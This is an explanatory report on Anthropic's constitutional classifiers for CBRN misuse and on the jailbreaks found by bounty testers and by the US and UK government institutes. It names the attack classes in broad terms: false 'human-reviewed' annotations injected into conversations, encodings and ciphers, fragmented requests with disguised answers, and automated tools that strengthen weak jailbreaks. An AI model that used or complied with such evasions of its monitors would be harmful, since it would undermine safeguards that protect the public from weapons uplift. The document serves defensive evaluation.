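# Government tests of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers: the universal jailbreaks reported in 2025 and what followed

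## The classifiers and the case for them, February to May 2025

Constitutional classifiers are AI models that monitor conversations with another AI model and block dangerous content. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, developed them to keep Claude from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It published the method in early 2025 and in May used it to guard a commercial model, Claude Opus 4. Two government bodies, America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), attacked successive versions of the classifiers with Anthropic's consent. That September, Anthropic disclosed in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that both bodies had repeatedly got past them.

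### Jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past this training or any other safeguard around the model. It may work on one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain, so anyone who has one in effect has a model with no safeguards in that domain.

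Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks because it was concerned with non-experts who could not make such a weapon alone and would need help at many points in a long process. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the method, argues that AI makes a real difference to such people only if its answers are specific and reliable and cover the vast majority of the questions that come up along the way. The answers must be reliable because a novice cannot check them.

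The paper includes a toy model of this, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten steps is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration, and its result depends mostly on the assumption of independence. That assumption fails with a universal jailbreak, because success on one question makes success on the others likely.

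Sources disagree about how many questions a jailbreak must get answered to count as "universal", and the definition used can determine whether a test found any. In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* referred only to "a defined number" of harmful questions. Sharma and colleagues refer to the vast majority of queries in a domain, while the blog post that accompanied their paper, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), requires a detailed answer to every question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the successor system, requires only a simple majority. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of several companies' models, requires a success rate above 75% in at least one domain.

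### How the first system worked

The method starts from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that sorts content into permitted and forbidden classes. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. Anthropic had a language model that was not trained to refuse use these rules to write requests in every class, with both harmful and harmless answers. Software then produced more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another automated process invented new attacks. Contractors supplied ordinary harmless requests so that the classifiers could learn what to allow. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can amend the rules and generate new training data without waiting to collect real requests for help with weapons.

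Anthropic used the data to train two classifiers, both language models adapted to this task. The input classifier reads the user's whole request. Its training examples include requests that try to set up a code with the model, because a coded answer might look harmless on its own. The output classifier reads the answer while the model is generating it, so users can still see text appear as it is written. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

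The classifier judges an answer while it is still being written, producing an estimate, p(t), after each token *t*. Comparing every p(t) with the correct label for the whole answer keeps training stable. In use, though, a single high score ends the answer, so the highest score so far, m(t), is what matters. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained on a blend of the two, (1 − ω) × p(t) + ω × m(t), and raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of the training run.

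To see what each part contributed, Anthropic replayed a random sample of prompts from its first human test. A model with no refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and ordinary refusal training lowered that only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced the figure to 2%, and using both the input and output classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier checked answers without the request, so it could miss a harmful answer whose meaning depended on the question. Anthropic later fixed this with an exchange classifier, which checks the request and answer together.

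### The first tests

Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported the launch of the first human test on 8 August 2024. Anthropic ran it with HackerOne, a bug bounty company, as a programme that paid outsiders for the weaknesses they reported. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and an estimated 183 took an active part. They tried to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was protected by a prototype of the classifiers. The top reward was $15,000 for a single method that drew answers to ten CBRN questions. Anthropic described the system's architecture to participants. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their answers had passed and let them try once more.

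A language model graded each answer against a list of key points taken from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer passed if it scored at least half of the unguarded average. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, the source of the often repeated "over 3,000 hours". None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. When the researchers required the full detail of an unguarded model, no report passed on more than five questions, and no tester passed on more than six across all of their reports.

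Nine reports passed on more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail bar, so a definition of a universal jailbreak that required only a majority at that level of detail would have raised the count from zero to nine. Sharma and colleagues reasonably respond that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grader, either by rewording a question until it was close to harmless or by drawing out very long answers that gained points through length. Much of that material would have been of little use to an attacker. But this also means the score was a rough measure of danger, and they concede that it could err in both directions.

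The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic then built an updated version with smaller classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, new thresholds, a much longer list of permitted content, and rules about chemical weapons only. The best-known figures are for this version. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts against the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant, though the increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. The classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

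Those tests were automated, so the thousands of hours of human attacks and the tolerable drawbacks belong to two different systems. Someone who read only the paper's abstract could easily have attributed both to one system.

### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by its constitutional classifiers, answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried. Anthropic analysed the 339 who got past at least one question. Together they spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four teams did on the sixth and seventh.

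HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that one of the four teams used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline case, and the remaining two used several separate jailbreaks. The team with the borderline case had to change its method between questions and feed in parts of the previous answer. Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000 in total. The most effective techniques were of familiar kinds: ciphers and other encodings, role-play, innocuous substitutes for telltale words, and prompt injection, which inserts instructions that divert the model from its intended behavior.

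Anthropic fairly pointed out that the contest was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader showed participants when they had succeeded, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing vulnerabilities as they appeared. But participants had only a week, and Anthropic didn't announce the cash prizes until the third day.

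The more useful result is how long the work took. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each successful attacker needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Even after answering seven questions, they needed at least three hours for the eighth. Their passing answers scored lower on average than an unguarded model's on seven of the eight questions. That finding is weaker than it looks, because contestants moved on as soon as an answer passed and had no reason to improve it.

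Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* repeats remarks by Mrinank Sharma, who led the research team, that no security system is perfect and that the important thing is how much work a jailbreak takes. Alex Robey, who studies jailbreaks at Carnegie Mellon University, placed Anthropic's method "at the frontier of blocking harmful queries" in SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025).

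### The second bounty and ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) opened a second, invitation-only bounty, this time on classifiers it planned to deploy. It offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the unreleased system, which guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The programme ended on 18 May, and on 22 May its participants moved to a new bounty for Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic said at the time that this bounty and its other tests had turned up a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had a remedy for each. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published firmer numbers. They reported 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities" in 695,000 queries against a two-classifier system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the score of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight, and these took an average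 of 27 hours to find. The paper does not name the campaign, but the guarded model and the design both match the May bounty, so the numbers probably come from it. If so, by about the time Claude Opus 4 went on sale, testers had found several jailbreaks that were universal in the strict sense of working on every question.

Anthropic released that model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to a model's abilities. The policy requires ASL-3 once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this but could no longer rule it out, so it activated the protections as a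 precaution. In internal tests, the model had advised novices more effectively than its predecessors, according to Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

The classifiers thus had to stop novices, alone or in groups, who would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. The other half of ASL-3 protected the model's weights, the trained numbers that a thief could use to run the model without safeguards. Those measures were aimed at criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and similar groups, but not at states that target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic wrote that ASL-3 did not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to withhold single facts that are commonly available. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the February challenge had been about chemical weapons.

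Anthropic backed up the live classifiers with several other safeguards. Claude itself was still trained to refuse harmful requests. Slower, more powerful classifiers searched past conversations for jailbreaks that the live ones had missed, and outside firms monitored public forums and black markets. The bounty also continued. Customers with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption, which Anthropic granted only after vetting them.

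Much of the plan depended on quick repair. When someone reported a jailbreak, a language model would write many variations on it and Anthropic would retrain the classifier on them. The company tried this on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier human testing. Retraining on variations of the first half cut the success rate on the second half from 11% to 0.53%. A new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to make, though deploying it could take days. Anthropic also warned that some attacks would expose deeper faults, and that fixing those could take weeks or months of work on a new architecture.

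Evidence on the release version was more limited. It blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from earlier bounty testing, against 93.1% for the prototype, but those attacks had not been designed to beat it. The production classifiers were also smaller than the prototype's, and Anthropic had tuned them to refuse less. In one small trial, 24 people with no background in biology tried to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. The eight who used a guarded model with an expert's jailbreak did no better than the eight who had only internet search, while the eight with an unguarded model did significantly better. This suggests that the jailbreak badly degraded the model's answers, though Anthropic cautioned against assuming that other jailbreaks would do the same.

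### What one could believe in May 2025

The tests supported the claim that the classifiers made universal jailbreaks harder to find. Before the classifiers, these jailbreaks were easy to find and almost anyone could use them. With the classifiers in place, a skilled attacker needed about a working week to find one. Anthropic did not claim that the classifiers would stop every universal jailbreak. It forecast that highly effective, publicly known ones would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. That forecast assumed that the company would detect and fix them quickly. It had tried this on stored data but had barely begun to do it with a model on sale.

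Readers could also reasonably doubt how well the result would hold against stronger attackers. Nearly all of the published evidence came from Anthropic, and the human testing was done by people working for prizes who could not see the classifiers' scores or practise on an unguarded copy of the model. Sharma and colleagues thank the UK institute for attacking prototypes, but the case in their paper rests on the bounty. They expected continued testing to reveal more vulnerabilities. A reader in May 2025 had good reason to expect the same, but could not reliably estimate how much faster a well-equipped team would find them.

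## What the government testers found, as reported in September 2025

The government testers had much better access than the bounty hunters. Anthropic's blog post of 12 September 2025 is still the main public account of what they found.

### The two institutes

CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. Under the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), it makes voluntary agreements with AI companies and leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

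AISI is its British counterpart, set up after the first AI safety summit in 2023. It too had "Safety" in its name until February 2025, when the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that AISI would focus on serious security risks, including chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

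Companies take part voluntarily. The American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and NIST planned from the start to work closely with the British institute in giving both companies feedback. MeriTalk reported that CAISI later renegotiated the agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The administration at one point asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, but had withdrawn the request by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

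Anthropic's work with the institutes began as consultation and grew over about a year into regular testing. Each institute attacked several versions of the classifiers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before those models were released. Quartz reported at the time that both institutes also examined Claude Opus 4 itself before its release, looking at catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and autonomous abilities.

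### What the testers could see

Anthropic gave the testers prototypes of the classifiers before launch, so the testers could report a weakness before it reached a public product and then attack the repaired version.

The testers also had versions of the models with no safeguards, with some, and with all of them. Someone who attacks only the full system often can't tell whether Claude refused or a classifier blocked the attempt. With the separate versions, the testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added defence. The unprotected models also helped with scoring. A jailbroken answer may be vague or wrong, and comparing it with the same model's unrestricted answer shows how much useful detail it kept.

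Anthropic gave the testers documents that helped them decide where to look. These covered the design of the safeguards, their documented weaknesses, and the content policies, including specific forbidden requests and the criteria for judging answers. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the companies also shared training data, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned sharing any.

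The live classifier scores were probably the most valuable part of the testers' access. An ordinary user learns only whether the system blocked an answer, but the scores also showed testers how close an attempt came to passing and whether the latest change had helped. They could therefore improve an attack in small steps instead of guessing. The testers were also in daily contact with Anthropic's engineers during critical phases.

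The bounty hunters had neither the scores nor an unguarded model, and a real attacker has even less information. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), published the same day as Anthropic's post, reports that in similar tests of OpenAI's models, AISI's access let it find some failures that would have been much harder for malicious users to find.

That is a fair caution about how soon a stranger would find a jailbreak, but it applies much less to using one. If a finished universal jailbreak leaks, or someone else finds it independently, people can use it without special access.

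### The five findings

Anthropic listed five findings as examples, so there may have been others. In its post, Anthropic described all five only as broad classes of attack, and they are described the same way here.

The first was prompt injection. The testers found that certain annotations in a conversation, such as a false claim that a human had already reviewed it, could get harmful material past early classifiers entirely. A classifier should treat everything in a conversation as material to be judged, but these classifiers let some of it influence the verdict. They are language models, and they receive a false claim about a text in the same way as the text itself, so they have no simple way to tell the two apart. Anthropic said it had patched these weaknesses.

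The second finding, which had the largest consequences, was a universal jailbreak the testers developed that encoded harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's standard detection methods missed them. The classifiers depended on recognising harmful content in the text they read. The encoding prevented this, but the model could still work with the content. Anthropic did not say which classifier failed, or why training the input classifier to spot coded exchanges had not been enough.

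Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack rather than patching this one jailbreak. The vulnerability was evidently one of the deeper faults that, as Anthropic had warned in May, retraining alone would not fix. CyberScoop attributed the decision to the jailbreak's severity, but Anthropic cited the underlying class of vulnerability. Anthropic published no measure of severity, and the post did not explain the new design.

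The third finding concerned ciphers and character substitutions, which were similar to techniques used in the February challenge. The testers showed that training the classifiers on disguised examples had not prepared them well enough for other disguises. Anthropic said that its improved detection could now block disguised content "regardless of encoding method". That is a very strong claim, because the number of possible encodings is unlimited, and Anthropic offered no test results to support it.

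For the fourth finding, the testers tailored their methods to Anthropic's defences and obfuscated both the model's inputs and its outputs. One approach was to break harmful text into pieces that looked innocent within a wider context. This defeats a classifier that relies on finding a recognisably harmful passage. Anthropic called the results universal jailbreaks and responded with "targeted improvements" to its filters. The tailoring suggests that the testers' inside knowledge mattered, though Anthropic did not say how much.

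Finally, the testers built automated systems that improve an attack over repeated attempts, and had recently used one to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. The case Anthropic made in May had rested largely on the amount of skilled work a universal jailbreak took. If software can do much of that work, hours of human labour become a poor measure of protection, and a weak jailbreak matters more because it may be developed into a strong one. It is unclear how well the method would work for an outsider, because Anthropic did not say whether the software used the classifier scores, without which each attempt would yield much less information. Anthropic said it was using the result to improve its safeguards, but did not report a completed fix.

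Anthropic called the encoding, obfuscation and automated attacks "universal", but not the prompt injections or the ciphers, even though an annotation that defeats detection entirely sounds as if it could work on many questions. If the three universal entries don't overlap, the testers found at least four universal jailbreaks.

The post does not give the definition needed to judge how strong these jailbreaks were. In a separate document on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic defined a "highly effective" universal jailbreak as one that extracts detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies (2025) set no numerical threshold.

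The institutes also examined Anthropic's reasoning about risk. Anthropic credited them with challenging its assumptions about what evidence it needed, how it monitored released models and how quickly it could respond to an attack. They identified places where its account of the threats might need more support, but Anthropic did not say what they were.

### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic gave no figures, such as how many weaknesses the testers found, how many hours they spent or how often their attacks worked. Its post also does not name the kind of weapon or other harm that the test questions concerned. Anthropic had good reason to withhold the details of the attacks, but the total hours would be little help to an attacker, and the company had published such figures for its first bounty.

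The most important omission is how many hours the government teams needed to beat the classifiers. By May 2025 there were estimates of how long a skilled outsider needed. A comparable figure for the government teams would have shown how much their extra access and expertise sped up the work, which was the main question the earlier tests could not settle.

It is also unclear whether any of the weaknesses affected a product on sale. Anthropic wrote that the testers found vulnerabilities "both before and after deployment". This most naturally means that some affected classifiers already in use, but the testers kept receiving newer versions, so the phrase might refer only to when they made the discoveries. Anthropic did not date any of the five findings. The automated jailbreak is the most likely to have still worked on a released model in September, since it was recent and Anthropic was still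 responding to it, but this is an inference.

Anthropic credited the findings to the government testers as a group and did not say which institute made each one. Davies later confirmed that his team at AISI had found and reported a number of attacks on the constitutional classifiers and helped to fix them, but he did not match those attacks to Anthropic's list.

### What the institutes and OpenAI published

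Neither institute published its own findings alongside Anthropic's. The AI Security Institute issued a short statement the same day, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which confirms that the work was voluntary and that both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. It refers readers to the companies' posts for the results.

CAISI's statement, published by NIST as *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), followed on 25 September. It credits the centre's research with AISI for "concrete security improvements" at both companies. It gives no technical detail either, and also refers readers to the companies. Both governments confirmed that the testing took place and was useful, but left the companies to describe the findings. CAISI is unlikely to publish those findings soon, since it had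 stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to ABC News.

OpenAI disclosed more, including which institute had done what and some numbers. CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and other software on a user's behalf, and found two new vulnerabilities. At first CAISI thought attackers could not exploit them. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

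AISI's work for OpenAI was closer to the tests of Anthropic's classifiers. From May 2025 it looked for universal jailbreaks in the safeguards against biological misuse on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. As at Anthropic, it had access to prototypes, models without safeguards and internal policies. It could also read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. During the tests, OpenAI switched off its system for banning accounts. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, while others exposed configuration faults in the product that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

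AISI found universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitors both by hand and with automated techniques, so it plausibly also built the software behind Anthropic's fifth finding. But Anthropic said that both institutes had tested its classifiers, so CAISI could have built the software or helped build it.

OpenAI's post also reports that AISI judged the safeguards to have become substantially stronger during the collaboration. By the end of the most intensive period, finding a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. An ordinary user who tried this would probably have lost their account before succeeding. Anthropic published no such assessment from either institute. Apart from NIST's general reference to improvements, the only public evidence in September 2025 that Anthropic's repairs had worked was the company's own account.

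## How Anthropic rebuilt the classifiers, up to January 2026

Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it had restructured its safeguards, but it did not describe the new structure. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic described a new design in detail. This is probably the structure announced in September, or a later version of it, although Anthropic did not connect the two in either place.

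The main evidence is that the attacks are similar. Cunningham and colleagues begin with two kinds of attack that beat the older classifiers. One breaks harmful text into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, and the other gets the model to disguise its answer. Anthropic had credited the government testers with attacks of both kinds. The researchers also thank CAISI and AISI for red-teaming versions of the system, but they thank the research organisation FAR.AI and the bounty hunters for the same thing, and they do not say who found which weakness. The similarity is also inexact, because Anthropic had linked the restructuring to the encoding jailbreak and answered the fragmentation attacks with narrower improvements.

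The timing fits too. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, it said it had cut false alarms tenfold since first describing the classifiers, and by half since May. Cunningham and colleagues later published refusal rates that match these reductions: 0.38% for the system of early 2025, 0.073% for its successor and 0.038% for the first version of the new design. If the match is not a coincidence, the new design was in use within weeks of the September announcement.

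Part of the redesign was meant to reduce the computing power the classifiers use. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already studied how to detect jailbreaks more efficiently by reusing computations that the guarded model makes anyway, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. The government findings may explain why the classifiers now read both sides of a conversation, but they don't explain why the system uses so much less computing power.

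### Why two separate classifiers failed

In the older system, neither the input classifier nor the output classifier checked the whole exchange. If a request arrives in fragments, the harmful question appears only when the model puts them together, after the input classifier has checked the request. If the request also tells the model to disguise its answer, the output classifier may receive text that looks innocent to anyone who doesn't know the disguise.

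More training could not fully solve this. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a classifier can learn to recognise many disguises, such as standard encodings, because they are readable without the request. But when the meaning of an answer depends on the request, the output classifier lacks the information it needs.

### The exchange classifier

Anthropic's remedy was the exchange classifier. It first checks the request alone, as the input classifier did. Then, as the model generates its response, it checks each new batch of tokens together with the rest of the conversation. It stores its computations for text it has already processed, so it doesn't have to repeat them.

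Cunningham and colleagues expected this change to help against fragmented requests because the model often reassembles the pieces as it begins to answer, in ways that resemble ciphers the classifiers were trained on. They also expected disguised answers to be easier to recognise next to the instructions for disguising them. The existing input classifier worked well when Anthropic gave it the answers too, so the change needed no special training.

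Anthropic chose to use an exchange classifier alone, which was simpler than keeping the output classifier as a further layer of defence. It still cost about 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers, because it used a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 to read the answers, where the old output classifier had used a smaller one.

Human testers found two high-risk vulnerabilities (attacks that worked on more than five of the eight questions) in the exchange classifier over 226,000 queries, a little under half the old system's rate. One of these attacks worked on all eight questions. Its finder reported spending 100 hours on it, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four such attacks on the old system.

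### The cascade

Few conversations with Claude have anything to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computing power. Anthropic's next system was a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. The small classifier can be allowed many false alarms, because each one only uses some extra computing power and doesn't block the user.

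Anthropic built the large classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5. The small classifier was about a third of its size and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from updating the large classifier, which reduced compute by a factor of three by itself. Everything else, including the cascade, contributed less than a factor of two. The small classifier still ran on every exchange, which made up about 77% of the remaining compute.

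A cascade also has the weakness that an exchange the small classifier misses never reaches the large one, so an attacker may need to fool only the weaker of the two. Anthropic dealt with this by setting the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its earlier red-teaming. This protects well against known kinds of attack but is weaker evidence of protection against new ones.

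### The probe

To reduce computation further, Anthropic replaced the small classifier with a probe. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. This takes little extra computation because the guarded model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues give an example based on Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

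Such a simple device makes mistakes, and Anthropic changed the training in two ways to reduce them. The first was smoothing, which averages the scores over 16 consecutive tokens. A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless conversation, but with smoothing only a sustained run of high scores counts as a sign of harm. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives older tokens less weight, which requires storing only one number.

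Anthropic also changed the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous, weighting every token equally would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout that paragraph. Anthropic gave each token a weight that rises exponentially with the probe's own score. Tokens that look harmless then barely affect the loss, so the probe can rate the opening as safe without a penalty. A high score in a harmless exchange is penalised heavily, which is appropriate because, once the probe is in use, a single alarm stops the answer.

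Cunningham and colleagues also tried the first classifiers' training method on the probe, and found that the new weighting with smoothing worked better.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. It missed about 1.4% of attacks, better than the small classifier and almost as good as the large one. However, it also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so using the probe alone could inconvenience chemists and biologists.

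Averaging the probe's score with the large classifier's let through fewer attacks than using either alone. The probe's scores correlated less with the large classifier's than the other classifier's did, which suggests that the probe picks up different signs of harm. Anthropic also argued that attackers would find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its final output. The researchers did not test that claim separately, and the attacks were a fixed collection that nobody had adapted to the probe.

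### The final system

In the system that Anthropic settled on, the probe screens every exchange as the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe therefore keeps slightly more than half of the weight even after a much larger model has read the exchange.

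Anthropic tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues call this a shadow deployment, which usually means the system records its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system marked 0.05% of all traffic for refusal.

Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the updated system of early 2025.

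### Comparing the four systems

The figures below come from Cunningham and colleagues, except for the intervals in the last column, which are 95% Poisson intervals calculated from the counts, assuming that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate. Compute use is relative to the system with separate input and output classifiers.

| System | Guarded model | Computing cost | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
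|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

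The saving in computation is too large to doubt, but the gain in security is much less certain. The final system's vulnerability rate is about a quarter of the old one's, but it is based on a single vulnerability, and the intervals for the two rates overlap widely. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison is fairer. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the final system would account for at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time.

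The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is somewhat better. All three newer systems use one, and together they had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. If exchange classifiers made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would still occur by chance between 4% and 5% of the time. This calculation probably overstates the evidence because it treats queries as independent attempts. One tester may send thousands while developing a single attack, and several reports may involve the same flaw.

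The test conditions also changed. The guarded models were different, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifiers. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones to practise on, along with the grading rubrics. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid extra for more detailed answers and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Most of these changes should have helped or encouraged testers to find universal jailbreaks, which makes the low counts more impressive.

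Another change may have had the opposite effect. Each query had previously used up some of a tester's credits, but queries were now free. If testers then sent more queries for each attack they developed, the number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries would fall even if the classifiers were no better. The time spent on each discovery doesn't show clearly whether the classifiers had improved. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, which was longer than the quickest discovery in any earlier system, but those in the cascade had taken 33 hours on average.

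In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, no bounty tester got the final system to answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. This is also weaker evidence than it seems, because testers had found four such attacks on the old system in 695,000 queries. At that rate, the 198,000 queries sent to the final system would produce about one on average, and none about a third of the time.

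Anthropic announced that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of the final system. Whether that is correct depends on how "universal jailbreak" is defined. The one high-risk vulnerability must have worked on at least six of the eight questions, so it appears to qualify under the majority standard that Cunningham and colleagues use.

The comparison of refusal rates also favors the new system. Anthropic reported an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% was the increase in refusals under the early 2025 system, not its total refusal rate. The drop is about 32% when measured against the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues give for the previous generation. The final system also refused more traffic than either the exchange classifier or the cascade, although all of these rates are low.

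### What jailbreaks do to the model's abilities

An attack that gets past the classifiers may still not produce a useful answer, because the model has a harder task when it must piece together a hidden question and disguise its reply. Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but its score fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined fragmentation with disguised output.

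Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The more damaging attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing, and the other removed about half. Even the smaller loss would be a serious obstacle for a novice.

The researchers recognise that this is only partly reassuring. The two attacks reduced the model's performance by very different amounts, which suggests that someone could find others that reduce it less. Neither attack used the kind of disguise that only makes sense alongside the request, so the results don't show how much that method would reduce performance. A percentage loss also matters less as models improve, because a weakened version of a very capable model may still be good enough to help.

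In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that most jailbreaks it knew of appeared to reduce the model's abilities, sometimes substantially, but that this was based on limited testing. It was most concerned about universal jailbreaks that leave those abilities largely intact.

### The experts outside the bounty

The most important qualification to the bounty results is that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues report this in a footnote and add that it took "substantial effort and automated tools".

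They do not name the experts or report how many jailbreaks the experts found, how long the work took, or how many of the eight questions each jailbreak got the model to answer. The description would fit the government testers, who had by then built software that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one, but it could also fit FAR.AI.

The cascade had a better record in the bounty than the final system, at least by volume of testing. Bounty hunters sent it 569,000 queries without finding an attack that got full answers to all eight questions. At the old system's rate, they would have found about three. Yet experts with better tools found universal jailbreaks in the cascade. An absence of universal jailbreaks in the final system's smaller bounty is therefore weak evidence about what an expert team could do. Cunningham and colleagues do not report whether the same experts attacked the final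 system.

The abstract includes none of this. In another version of it, on the conference's website, Cunningham and colleagues present the cascade as their main result and write that no attack on it answered all eight questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. This is much more reassuring than the footnote, though the two may be consistent if the experts' jailbreaks worked on most but not all of the questions, or if the abstract refers only to the bounty.

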